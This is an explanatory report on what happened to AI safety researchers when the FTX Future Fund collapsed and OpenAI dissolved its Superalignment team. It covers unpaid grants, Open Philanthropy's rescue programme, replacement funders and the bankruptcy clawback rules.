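# What happens to AI safety researchers and their research when a funder suddenly withdraws

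## What did the FTX Future Fund and OpenAI promise, and how did each withdraw?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its largest technical part is alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The field spends most of its money on salaries and computing time, and it lost two large backers with little warning. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by a cryptocurrency fortune, collapsed in November 2022 with grants unpaid. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team worked on.

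Very few funders paid for AI safety research in 2022, so one new donor could change many people's plans within months. The largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), got most of its own money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The next largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, relied mainly on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and spent about $30 million that year. Smaller funds depended partly on the same donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, received around 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Government agencies had barely started funding the field, probably in part because the research concerned systems nobody had yet built, which made it an awkward fit for agencies used to established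 disciplines. When the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it came from Open Philanthropy. AI companies also funded safety work, but mostly by paying their own employees.

### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund was the FTX Foundation's grantmaking arm for long-term causes. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed the fund. Bankman-Fried had committed to giving away his fortune, which at one point exceeded $22 billion. The fund opened in late February 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

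In its first public update, that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 went to artificial intelligence, for about $20 million. AI was the fund's largest area by number but its third largest by money, behind effective altruism (the movement Bankman-Fried belonged to, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good) and protection against pandemics and other catastrophes.

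Most of the AI grants were made through regranting, in which a funder gives outside individuals a budget from which they recommend grants. The Future Fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until the autumn. When a regrantor recommended a promising student or project, the fund's staff screened the recommendation, chiefly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. These included 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, a higher proportion than in any of its other areas.

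Because approval was so fast, people could rearrange their careers based on a promise from the fund, in some cases before any money had arrived. The fund described a law student who had a pending offer from a law firm when a regrantor proposed full-time work on biosecurity policy. The grant was approved within 24 hours, and the student took it.

Dollar totals are a poor guide to how many people were in this position. The June figures break down as follows:

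| Size of grant | Number | Share of all grants | Money | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | 45% | $2M | under 2% |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | 39% | $20M | 15% |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | 16% | $109M | 83% |

The 41 largest grants made up the great majority of the money, and some went to organisations with substantial resources of their own. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, and its British charity had listed £23 million in assets in 2021. The 119 smallest grants averaged about $17,000. They included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer research and study, mainly in AI safety, and $37,500 to support one person's AI safety research. If the fund had defaulted on all 119 and honoured everything else, its total funding would have fallen by less than 2%, but more than a hundred recipients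 could have lost their income for a summer or longer.

Totals of this kind also mix grants that the funder has only promised with grants it has paid. For example, the Future Fund's sister foundation, Building a Stronger Future, promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million in instalments. Kahn reported that ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022 and learned in November that those due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. A promised grant can also go unpaid because the recipient refuses it. The Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to the statistics website Our World in Data, whose trustees turned the offer down after checking the donor. The fund put its awards at $160 million as of 1 September, but it is unclear from that total how much recipients had received.

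The most useful figure for AI safety alone is uncertain in the same way. A later count from the fund's public grants database comes to about $32 million between February and August 2022, including the $20 million in the June update. The count leaves out anything promised or paid after 1 August because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients of money from the last three months before the filing were the most likely to have to return it. The figure may still be too high, since the fund may not have paid every grant in the database. It is best read as the amount the fund had committed, which was very large for the field. In about half a year, the fund committed roughly two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy would spend on AI safety in all of 2023.

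### November 2022

The collapse took little more than a week. In early November, CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a worrying share of the balance sheet of Alameda Research, FTX's sister company, consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. If FTT lost its value, so would much of what Alameda owned. FTX soon ran short of cash, and Bankman-Fried's personal wealth fell by nearly 94%, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

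The fund's staff then resigned together. Reynolds dates this to Thursday 10 November and Kahn to Friday the 11th, the day of the bankruptcy filing. Thursday is likelier, since Reynolds's article was already online early on Friday morning. In their open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, they wrote that they could no longer "perform our work or process grants" and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. The five signatories included Nick Beckstead (the fund's chief executive), Aschenbrenner, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had advised the fund. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity, as they no longer worked for the fund and had no authority over its money.

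Grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and journalism lost their funder in the same week for the same reason, which had nothing to do with the quality of the research. In June, the fund had called its regranting programme the funding model it was most excited about, and it expected to continue the programme in some form.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

Eight months later, on 5 July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had signed the Future Fund's resignation letter, contributed to the announcement.

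Developers at the time aligned their models largely by having people judge the output, which fails once the output is too complex for people to judge. OpenAI proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so that machines would do most of the remaining research. To do this, the team would develop scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI output they could not check unaided. It would also study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot, search automatically for dangerous behaviour, and train deliberately misaligned models to see whether the team's tests detected them.

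Each of these could become a research direction, or agenda, meaning a question that several people work on using a shared method. The team's best-known example is weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measure how far the stronger model outperforms the weaker one. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, who may one day oversee AI more capable than themselves.

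A funder's commitment to a research direction can also draw many people into it within a short time. OpenAI openly recruited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch", and later added grants for outside researchers. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, and that 20% of the company's computing power was "not a small amount".

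OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The 20% therefore applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023, and the pledge would not grow as the company bought more. If, for illustration, OpenAI's computing power over the four years came to ten times that amount, the pledge would be 2% of the total. The pledge also had no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year.

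On any of the more generous readings of its promise, OpenAI fell far short. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Teams could ask for more between reviews, but the leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published its experiments on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, but one source said it couldn't carry out its more ambitious ideas because it lacked computing power. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares, but their account agrees with what Leike wrote under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

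The sources disagreed about when the shortages began. Five said they grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise before the board crisis made the shortages worse.

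### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike's followed within days. Leike explained the decision in a series of posts on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted Leike as having disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Leike thought the company had put products ahead of safety. News broke the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them internally.

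OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research "weeks ago". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also emphasised rigorous testing of the models then in development, which is different from working out how to control much more capable models that do not yet exist.

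There is a reasonable case for integration, since safety researchers may struggle to influence the people building the models if they work apart from them. Google and Meta had dispersed safety staff on similar grounds. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to ensure safety work gets resources and a voice in decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the company's argument than most, but still thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The refused requests complicate both positions, because the dedicated team had not secured the computing power either.

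Later testimony has made the date of the Superalignment team's closure less clear. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told a jury in May 2026 of learning at the end of 2024 that both the Superalignment team and Campbell's own AGI Readiness team would close. The reports from May 2024 are the better guide to Superalignment's closure because they appeared within days of it. Campbell's testimony is more useful on the company's direction. Campbell said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products over those years.

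After OpenAI disbanded the team, the pledge remained in altered form. In July 2024, US senators asked the company what steps it was taking to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did devote (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). On 1 August, Altman restated the commitment as one to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

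The original announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and listed the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. A pledge that covers all safety work is easier to meet than the one OpenAI announced. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company could fall short for most of the period and still say it intended to make up the difference.

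### Two kinds of withdrawal and three outcomes

FTX lost its money, whereas OpenAI changed its priorities even though it could have afforded the Superalignment programme many times over. OpenAI's value had reached $852 billion by 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, and *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* puts its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

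The two groups of researchers therefore lost different things. The Future Fund's grantees lost cash, often their whole income, and some faced a legal risk over money they had already spent. But they kept their projects, and another donor could in principle take over a grant on the same terms. OpenAI's researchers could keep their salaries, but they lost computing power and the freedom to choose their problem, and few outside funders could supply computing power on the scale OpenAI had promised. Outsiders could also take a wealthy company's withdrawal as a judgement that the research was not worth its cost, even if the company never said so, whereas a donor's bankruptcy is no evidence against the research it supported.

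Research that loses its funder can stall, migrate or persist. If it stalls, papers stop coming out, the staff move to other subjects, and no new grant appears. If it migrates to another institution or funder, it usually leaves a visible trace, such as a new employer's name on the papers or an entry in another funder's grants database. If it persists, the same people keep working and publishing without replacement funding.

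These signs can mislead. Papers lag behind the work, so one that appears a few months after a withdrawal probably reports research that the old funder paid for. Persistence is the hardest outcome to detect, because people working unpaid tend to publish slowly, and a year without papers looks much like a stall. A research direction can also continue after a researcher leaves the field, if someone elsewhere takes up the question. For an individual on a Future Fund grant, a new grant or job is usually the clearest evidence. For a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI reassigned, the employer stayed the same, so only the subject of later papers can show whether the research continued.

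## What happened to researchers whose FTX grants were never paid?

*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting it to take four years. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 towards tuition fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. The money had not arrived by November, but he thought it would come in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he saw the news about FTX, he did not realise at first that it affected him.

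His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February, less than twelve weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. A full year at Cambridge cost about £45,000, roughly a third of the promised grant, so replacing even part of it would have given him more time to look for the rest.

Kettnaker's case is the best-documented example of an unpaid Future Fund grant, but it may not be typical, because reporters covering a collapse tend to find the people it hurt most. His subject is also close to AI safety but not clearly part of it, and Howcroft does not report whether Kettnaker applied to the rescue programme that Open Philanthropy had opened in November.

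It is unclear how many others were in his position. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, based on announcements on the fund's deleted website. A student grantee guessed from the numbers in online groups that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That guess looks high, since in June the fund counted 119 grants under $50,000 to recipients of all kinds, although regrantors kept recommending grants after that. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI safety grantees lost money, found a new funder or left the field.

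### Who was most exposed

Unpaid grants did the most damage to people who had no other income and had bills due on fixed dates. These included students, whose universities charge fees whether or not a sponsor pays, and people who had given up a salary or turned down a job offer because they had been promised a grant. Someone who did that in September 2022 could have had neither the job nor the grant by mid-November.

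New organisations with a single funder had a similar problem on a larger scale. They had salaries to pay, little in reserve and few results to show another donor. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. Ajeya Cotra, who ran its technical AI safety grants, explained in September 2023 that this was because new organisations often brought complications that academic research and career grants did not.

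Professors were better protected because universities usually pay their salaries. If they lost a grant, they were more likely to lose a student, a postdoctoral researcher or some computing time than their own livelihood. Established organisations also had some protection, because Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments and to prevent costly disruption to its "core grantees", who were unlikely to include a student whom a regrantor had discovered that summer.

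Some researchers whose FTX grants were never paid had relied on a regrantor's recommendation. When the fund closed, they had to make their case again, often to funders who had never heard of them.

### Emergency money

The quickest help was small. On 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing, Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) described a scheme modelled on the fast grants that had supported Covid research, with a form that took under ten minutes to complete, and warned that the budget was small. A grant at the upper limit would have covered about two months of Kettnaker's costs. That could have been enough for someone waiting on a larger funder, but not for someone with no other prospect of funding.

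Within ten days of FTX's bankruptcy, people had set up a crowdfunding appeal and a job-matching service for affected grantees. The disruption may also have spread to people FTX had never funded. By early December, members of the effective altruism movement were publicly asking why the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate charity fund, seemed to have stopped paying grants it had already approved.

Only Open Philanthropy had enough money to take over many of the larger grants. But as FTX was failing, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy expected the pause to last about a month while it decided how selective to be. It would still make some urgent grants, particularly small ones, if they seemed very likely to meet the new standard.

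FTX's collapse was only one reason for the pause. If the Future Fund's grantees all applied to Open Philanthropy, it would have to fund a smaller proportion of its applicants. But the field was growing anyway, and Open Philanthropy's own capital had fallen with the stock market. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. It would probably have become more selective that winter even if FTX had survived.

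### Open Philanthropy's rescue programme

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in the three areas covered by the pause. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* set out who could apply:

- grantees who had never received some or all of the money the fund had committed;
- grantees who had received money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors;
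- grantees whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way, such as people who expected money from an organisation that the Future Fund had promised to support.

Grantees with enough savings to keep going for months could also apply, as could organisations that did not want to pay staff with money they might have to return.

The programme did not guarantee replacement funding. Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applications by the same standard as its other long-term grants, and warned that it might turn down "a sizeable fraction" of them. But it also planned to count the benefits of stability and continuity in an applicant's favour, so a project in progress had some advantage over an equally good new one.

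Applying to Open Philanthropy took little work. An applicant posting under the name Vael told other grantees that they only had to attach their old Future Fund proposal and write a description of under 150 words. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer urgent cases by the applicant's own deadline and others within six weeks, but said that borderline cases could take longer while it reconsidered its funding standard.

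Open Philanthropy was also short of people to read the applications. Its technical AI safety team had once been three people led by Nick Beckstead, who later became the Future Fund's chief executive, but all three had left by the end of 2021. Nobody then had sole charge of the programme until Cotra began making grants in autumn 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* (2023), Cotra was soon working full-time on "bailout grants" for Future Fund grantees and returned to more normal work only in late January 2023.

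Cotra's applicants were mostly academics who ran their own research groups. One grant from the programme gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise from training examples to new cases. With this money from Open Philanthropy, a research group affected by FTX's collapse could continue its work at the same university.

Individuals received less. Open Philanthropy records a total of $753,162 for the career transition plans of Future Fund grantees, but does not say how many people this covered. If each had received $25,000, the median size of a Long-Term Future Fund grant, the money would have supported about 30 people. The grant to Goldstein's group was nearly half as large as the total for these individuals. A career transition grant may also pay for retraining or a job search instead of the original project.

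Together, these two figures do not give the full cost of the rescue, because Open Philanthropy listed its grants to organisations separately. Five months after the call, a reader commented on it to ask how many grants the programme had made and for how much, but received no public answer there. Berger lists the programme among the highlights of the year's grantmaking, also without a total. These sources show that the rescue reached both research groups and individuals, but not what proportion of applicants it helped.

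### The higher bar

Readers of Karnofsky's announcement disagreed about how much of the gap Open Philanthropy should fill. Some wanted it to spend considerably more for a year or so. They argued that each extra dollar should now achieve much more than usual, because the people, the ideas and the Future Fund's vetting were still there and only the money was gone. They also argued that failing to help could discourage people from starting projects in future.

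Others replied that winning a Future Fund grant did not prove a project deserved one. Funding weaker projects for one to three years could waste money if they never found a permanent funder, and a three-month exit grant might serve the people involved better. The career transition grants had a similar purpose. One reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, to make use of their earlier judgement.

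Open Philanthropy's team leaders ranked nearly all of its long-term grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition.

Karnofsky then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year if its capital for this work had to last between 20 and 50 years. If investments grew by 5% a year after inflation, it could spend about 8% of the initial capital annually before running out in 20 years. Making the money last 50 years would lower that only to about 5.5%. He divided the ranked list into tiers and set the bar, the minimum value for money a grant had to offer to be funded, at a level the budget could sustain.

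Open Philanthropy published the results on 30 January 2023 in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. By value, about 40% of its own grants from those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright, and another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have passed. He did not consider the other 45% bad grants, and he expected total long-term funding to stay level or rise because so many good projects now had no other funder.

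The same proposal could therefore have been accepted in mid-2022 and rejected in early 2023. Karnofsky gave figures only for Open Philanthropy's own grants, so it is unclear how the Future Fund's would have fared. The fund checked its grants quickly and fairly lightly, which is a reason to expect that fewer of them would pass.

Individuals who turned to the Long-Term Future Fund also faced a higher standard there. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available to the field, according to its report on recent grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Under the new standard, it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Its managers also reconsidered how much to pay researchers. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had been aiming for about 30% below an industry salary. He now thought it plausible that the fund should pay substantially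 less, even if that meant losing talented people, so that the field could better survive the next shock.

### The new grantmakers of 2023

Several new funding sources opened in 2023. Lightspeed Grants planned to give out $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, revived the Future Fund's regranting method with about $2 million. The Foresight Institute committed a little over $1 million to AI safety. The Nonlinear Network let people apply to many donors at once, although it is unclear how much money applicants received through it.

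Lightspeed, Manifund and Foresight together planned to give about $8 million, a quarter of what the Future Fund had committed to AI safety in half a year. Some of the $8 million came from Tallinn, who already funded the field as the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Lightspeed received roughly 600 applications requesting about $150 million in total, so its planned $5 million would have covered about 3% of that amount. The Nonlinear Network received about 500 applications. Adding the two numbers would overstate demand, because the same person could apply to both. The totals also don't show how many good projects went without money, since no one published how many rejected applications deserved funding.

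Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), almost twice what it had planned. The total included many grants to individuals of the kind the Future Fund used to make, such as $100,400 for research on agent foundations (the theory of how an idealised agent reasons and chooses), $50,300 for work on interpreting what happens inside AI models, and $10,600 to help someone build skills in alignment. The published list is good evidence that small grants became available again, but it does not identify anyone as a former Future Fund grantee, so it cannot show that the money went to people who had lost their grants.

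Lightspeed's awards, made in the second half of 2023, also came too late to help a student who had to leave in February.

By July 2023, alignment grantmakers were privately saying that they could not fund everything they wanted to support. For several years before that, they had complained of too few promising people and projects, and had usually had money left over. This account spread mainly by word of mouth, but it fits the published figures from Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund. The shortage was particularly bad for newcomers, who had received many of the Future Fund's smallest grants. A funder with plenty of money has good reason to train people who may become useful researchers later, but it makes more sense to support those who already are when money is short.

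### How much of the money was replaced?

No single series of figures covers every funder on the same basis. The most useful ones are these:

| Funder | What the figures cover | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | AI safety commitments | about $32M | none | none |
| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety | about $25M | about $25M by October | $40M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | All causes, including Lightspeed | about $18M | about $42M | over $19M in one round |

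The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $24 million more in 2023 than in 2022. That increase equals three-quarters of the Future Fund's commitments to AI safety, but this is the most it could have replaced, because some of the fund's money went to biosecurity and other causes. Open Philanthropy's technical grants had already reached their 2022 level by October 2023, and part of that money went to grantees who had lost FTX funding. On these figures, other funders replaced a large part of what the Future Fund had committed in 2022.

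The unpaid grants were worth far less than what the Future Fund might have gone on to give. At the pace of its first half-year, the fund would have committed about $64 million to AI safety in 2023. Researchers had planned around possible future funding as well as the grants they already held. A student who hoped to apply in 2023 lost an opportunity that would not appear in any record of unpaid grants.

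Estimates of total AI safety spending differ. One projection from July 2023 put the major funders' spending that year at about 30% less than in 2022, assuming that Open Philanthropy would spend about $50 million. Critics thought this was too pessimistic because Open Philanthropy's published grants had already reached about $36 million by the end of July, a rate of about $60 million a year.

The objection was reasonable, but the later count for Open Philanthropy was only about $46 million, below even the projection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made up some of the difference. It had expected to give between $9 million and $21 million in the second half of 2023, and it gave slightly more than $21 million. It gave about $30 million over the whole year, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million, so the three largest philanthropic sources of AI safety money spent about $80 million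 in 2023.

If $80 million was 30% less than in 2022, annual funding had fallen by about $34 million, slightly more than the Future Fund's total commitments. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the growth in Tallinn's giving, unless Open Philanthropy sharply cut its spending on AI policy and other non-technical work. Some fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Annual totals are also erratic because Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year grants. In 2021 it made a five-year grant of $11 million, all of which is assigned to 2021 when grants are counted by award date. A small change in a yearly total may therefore reflect when a few large grants were signed.

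### How much of the shortage was due to FTX?

The Long-Term Future Fund's application numbers help to separate the causes. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The monthly average therefore almost doubled in 2022, even though the Future Fund was still offering its own grants for most of that year. The further rise of about 30% probably includes people who had lost Future Fund grants, but it also coincided with a surge of public interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Bergal and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed.

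In September 2023, the fund reported that it would be about $450,000 a month short over the next six months. FTX's collapse contributed by raising demand, but a change in the fund's relationship with Open Philanthropy probably mattered more. The two were trying to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's 2022 income, but now switched to matching small donors' contributions two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million in total.

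The fund was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, so the reported gap was about 45% of its spending, almost exactly the share Open Philanthropy had been providing. This may be partly a coincidence, since the matching scheme replaced some of the money, but it suggests that the fund would have been short of money even without the extra applicants.

The effect on researchers was much the same as if another funder had withdrawn. In early July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. It had also approved a $220,000 grant for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner, but had not yet paid it when it published its report. Eight months after the Future Fund collapsed, AI safety researchers were again waiting for money a funder had agreed in principle to give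 them.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had money for technical research but too few people to give it out. Cotra was its only full-time grantmaker in the area until October 2023, and put off inviting open applications because there would have been no time to read them. Open Philanthropy thought that with more staff it could easily have at least doubled its technical grants. Its staff later said they had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding among those they had missed, so a larger team might not have helped every applicant.

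The collapse made this worse by taking up the grantmaker's time as well as other funders' money. During the months Cotra spent on former Future Fund grantees, the programme had little capacity to look for anyone else. FTX's failure therefore also harmed researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, raised its technical safety grants to $40 million in 2024 and by late 2025 was on course to exceed $130 million for that year. It has acknowledged that it was slow to act on the growing value of technical safety work. Most of the increase in funding came at least two years after the Future Fund closed, too late for researchers who had fees or rent due in January 2023.

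## Did researchers who had been paid have to return the money?

Most researchers who had received small personal grants funded by FTX before November 2022 probably kept their money, but for two years they could not be sure they would. When a company goes bankrupt, the people running its estate (its remaining assets and legal claims) can demand the return of some payments it made before it failed, and share the proceeds among its creditors. Lawyers call this a clawback. FTX's estate recovered tens of millions of dollars from charities this way.

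### What the law allowed

US bankruptcy law gave the estate two main ways to recover a grant, and a separate deadline for going to court.

| Rule | Dates in FTX's case | Future Fund grants affected |
|---|---|---|
| Preference claim | Payments from 13 August to 11 November 2022 | Late grants, if the promise to pay counted as a debt |
| Fraudulent-transfer claim | Payments from 11 November 2020 to 11 November 2022 | All of them |
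| Deadline for suing | 11 November 2024 | All of them |

Preference claims stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors in full while the rest get little. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024) lets an estate recover a payment that an insolvent company made to a creditor in the 90 days before filing, if the payment settled an existing debt and left the creditor better off than a liquidation would have. Courts presume the company was insolvent during those 90 days. Recipients of less than $7,575 were exempt when FTX filed.

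Howcroft mentioned only this 90-day period when describing which grants were at risk. But the rule fits research grants poorly, because a donor's promise does not always create a debt. Grants from those 90 days were most at risk, since the estate could try both kinds of claim, but older grants were also at risk.

The greater danger was a fraudulent-transfer claim, which does not require the recipient to have done anything wrong. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548* covers payments a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy while intending to defraud its creditors. It also covers payments for which the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value", if it was insolvent at the time or had too little capital for its business. The second rule makes gifts vulnerable. Creditors can sell a van the company bought for $40,000, but a $40,000 gift to alignment research leaves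 them nothing to sell, however good the research is.

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that they gave something of value to the bankrupt company itself. Research that benefits the public does not obviously count. The law protects some charitable donations, but only those made by a "natural person" to a qualifying organisation. This excludes donations from a company and grants to an individual researcher. The law also does not protect donations made with the intent to defraud creditors.

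The estate would still have had to prove its case. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustee's Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, courts do not presume insolvency in fraudulent transfer claims, as they do in preference claims, and they require clear and convincing evidence of an intent to defraud. *Enhancing the Estate* explains that an estate can also challenge payments more than two years old by taking over a creditor's rights under state law.

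The two-year period for past payments runs backwards from the bankruptcy and is separate from the deadline for suing, which is also two years but runs forwards. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546* generally gives an estate two years to sue from the court's order for relief, which in a voluntary bankruptcy like FTX's is the filing itself. The estate could therefore sue in October 2024 over a grant paid in March 2022, although the payment was by then more than two and a half years old.

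### A $40,000 grant

Suppose the Future Fund paid a researcher $40,000 on 1 June 2022 for ten months of alignment research. By the day of the bankruptcy, the researcher had spent $20,000 on rent, tax and computing time.

The payment came too early for a preference claim, but a fraudulent-transfer claim could cover all $40,000, even though the researcher had only $20,000 left. Spending the other half on the promised research was not in itself a defence, because the claim depends on what FTX received in return. Continuing the project would have used up the only money available to settle. Stopping would have preserved the $20,000, but five months of research would have been lost unless another funder, such as Open Philanthropy, replaced the money.

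In February 2023, FTX publicly asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. Its statement did not mention the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait. Our researcher would have had even more reason to wait, because suing to recover $40,000 made little financial sense.

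According to a comment on Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, in which the charity announced its own settlement, the estate's junior lawyers charged $750 to $1,000 an hour and its senior lawyers about $2,000. At $1,000 an hour, 40 hours of work would have cost as much as the whole grant. If the researcher could repay only the unspent half, the estate would have lost money after 20 hours. A letter demanding repayment cost far less and might have frightened the researcher into paying.

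The bankruptcy court's independent examiner reported in May 2024 that the estate's lawyers had started with the largest of more than 1,200 charitable donations and worked down (Cleary, 2024, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*). They concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. But Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and they did not know the estate's minimum, so a researcher with a $40,000 grant could not safely assume that it was too small to pursue.

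The deadline passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have extended it. The estate could then no longer pursue an American claim unless it had already sued or the researcher had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Letters and negotiations did not extend it. Researchers abroad had a little less certainty because the estate might in theory have sued under local law, which in New Zealand can allow six years, but it was unlikely to hire foreign lawyers over a small grant.

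By then, a researcher who had spent the whole grant was in the same legal position as one who had saved half of it. The researcher who saved half had given up five months of funded research in case of a lawsuit, but was never sued.

### What the organisations returned

Large grants were worth pursuing. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to Cleary. That is at most about $1.4 million each on average, far more than most individual researchers had received. The total covers every cause FTX supported, so it does not show how much came from AI safety.

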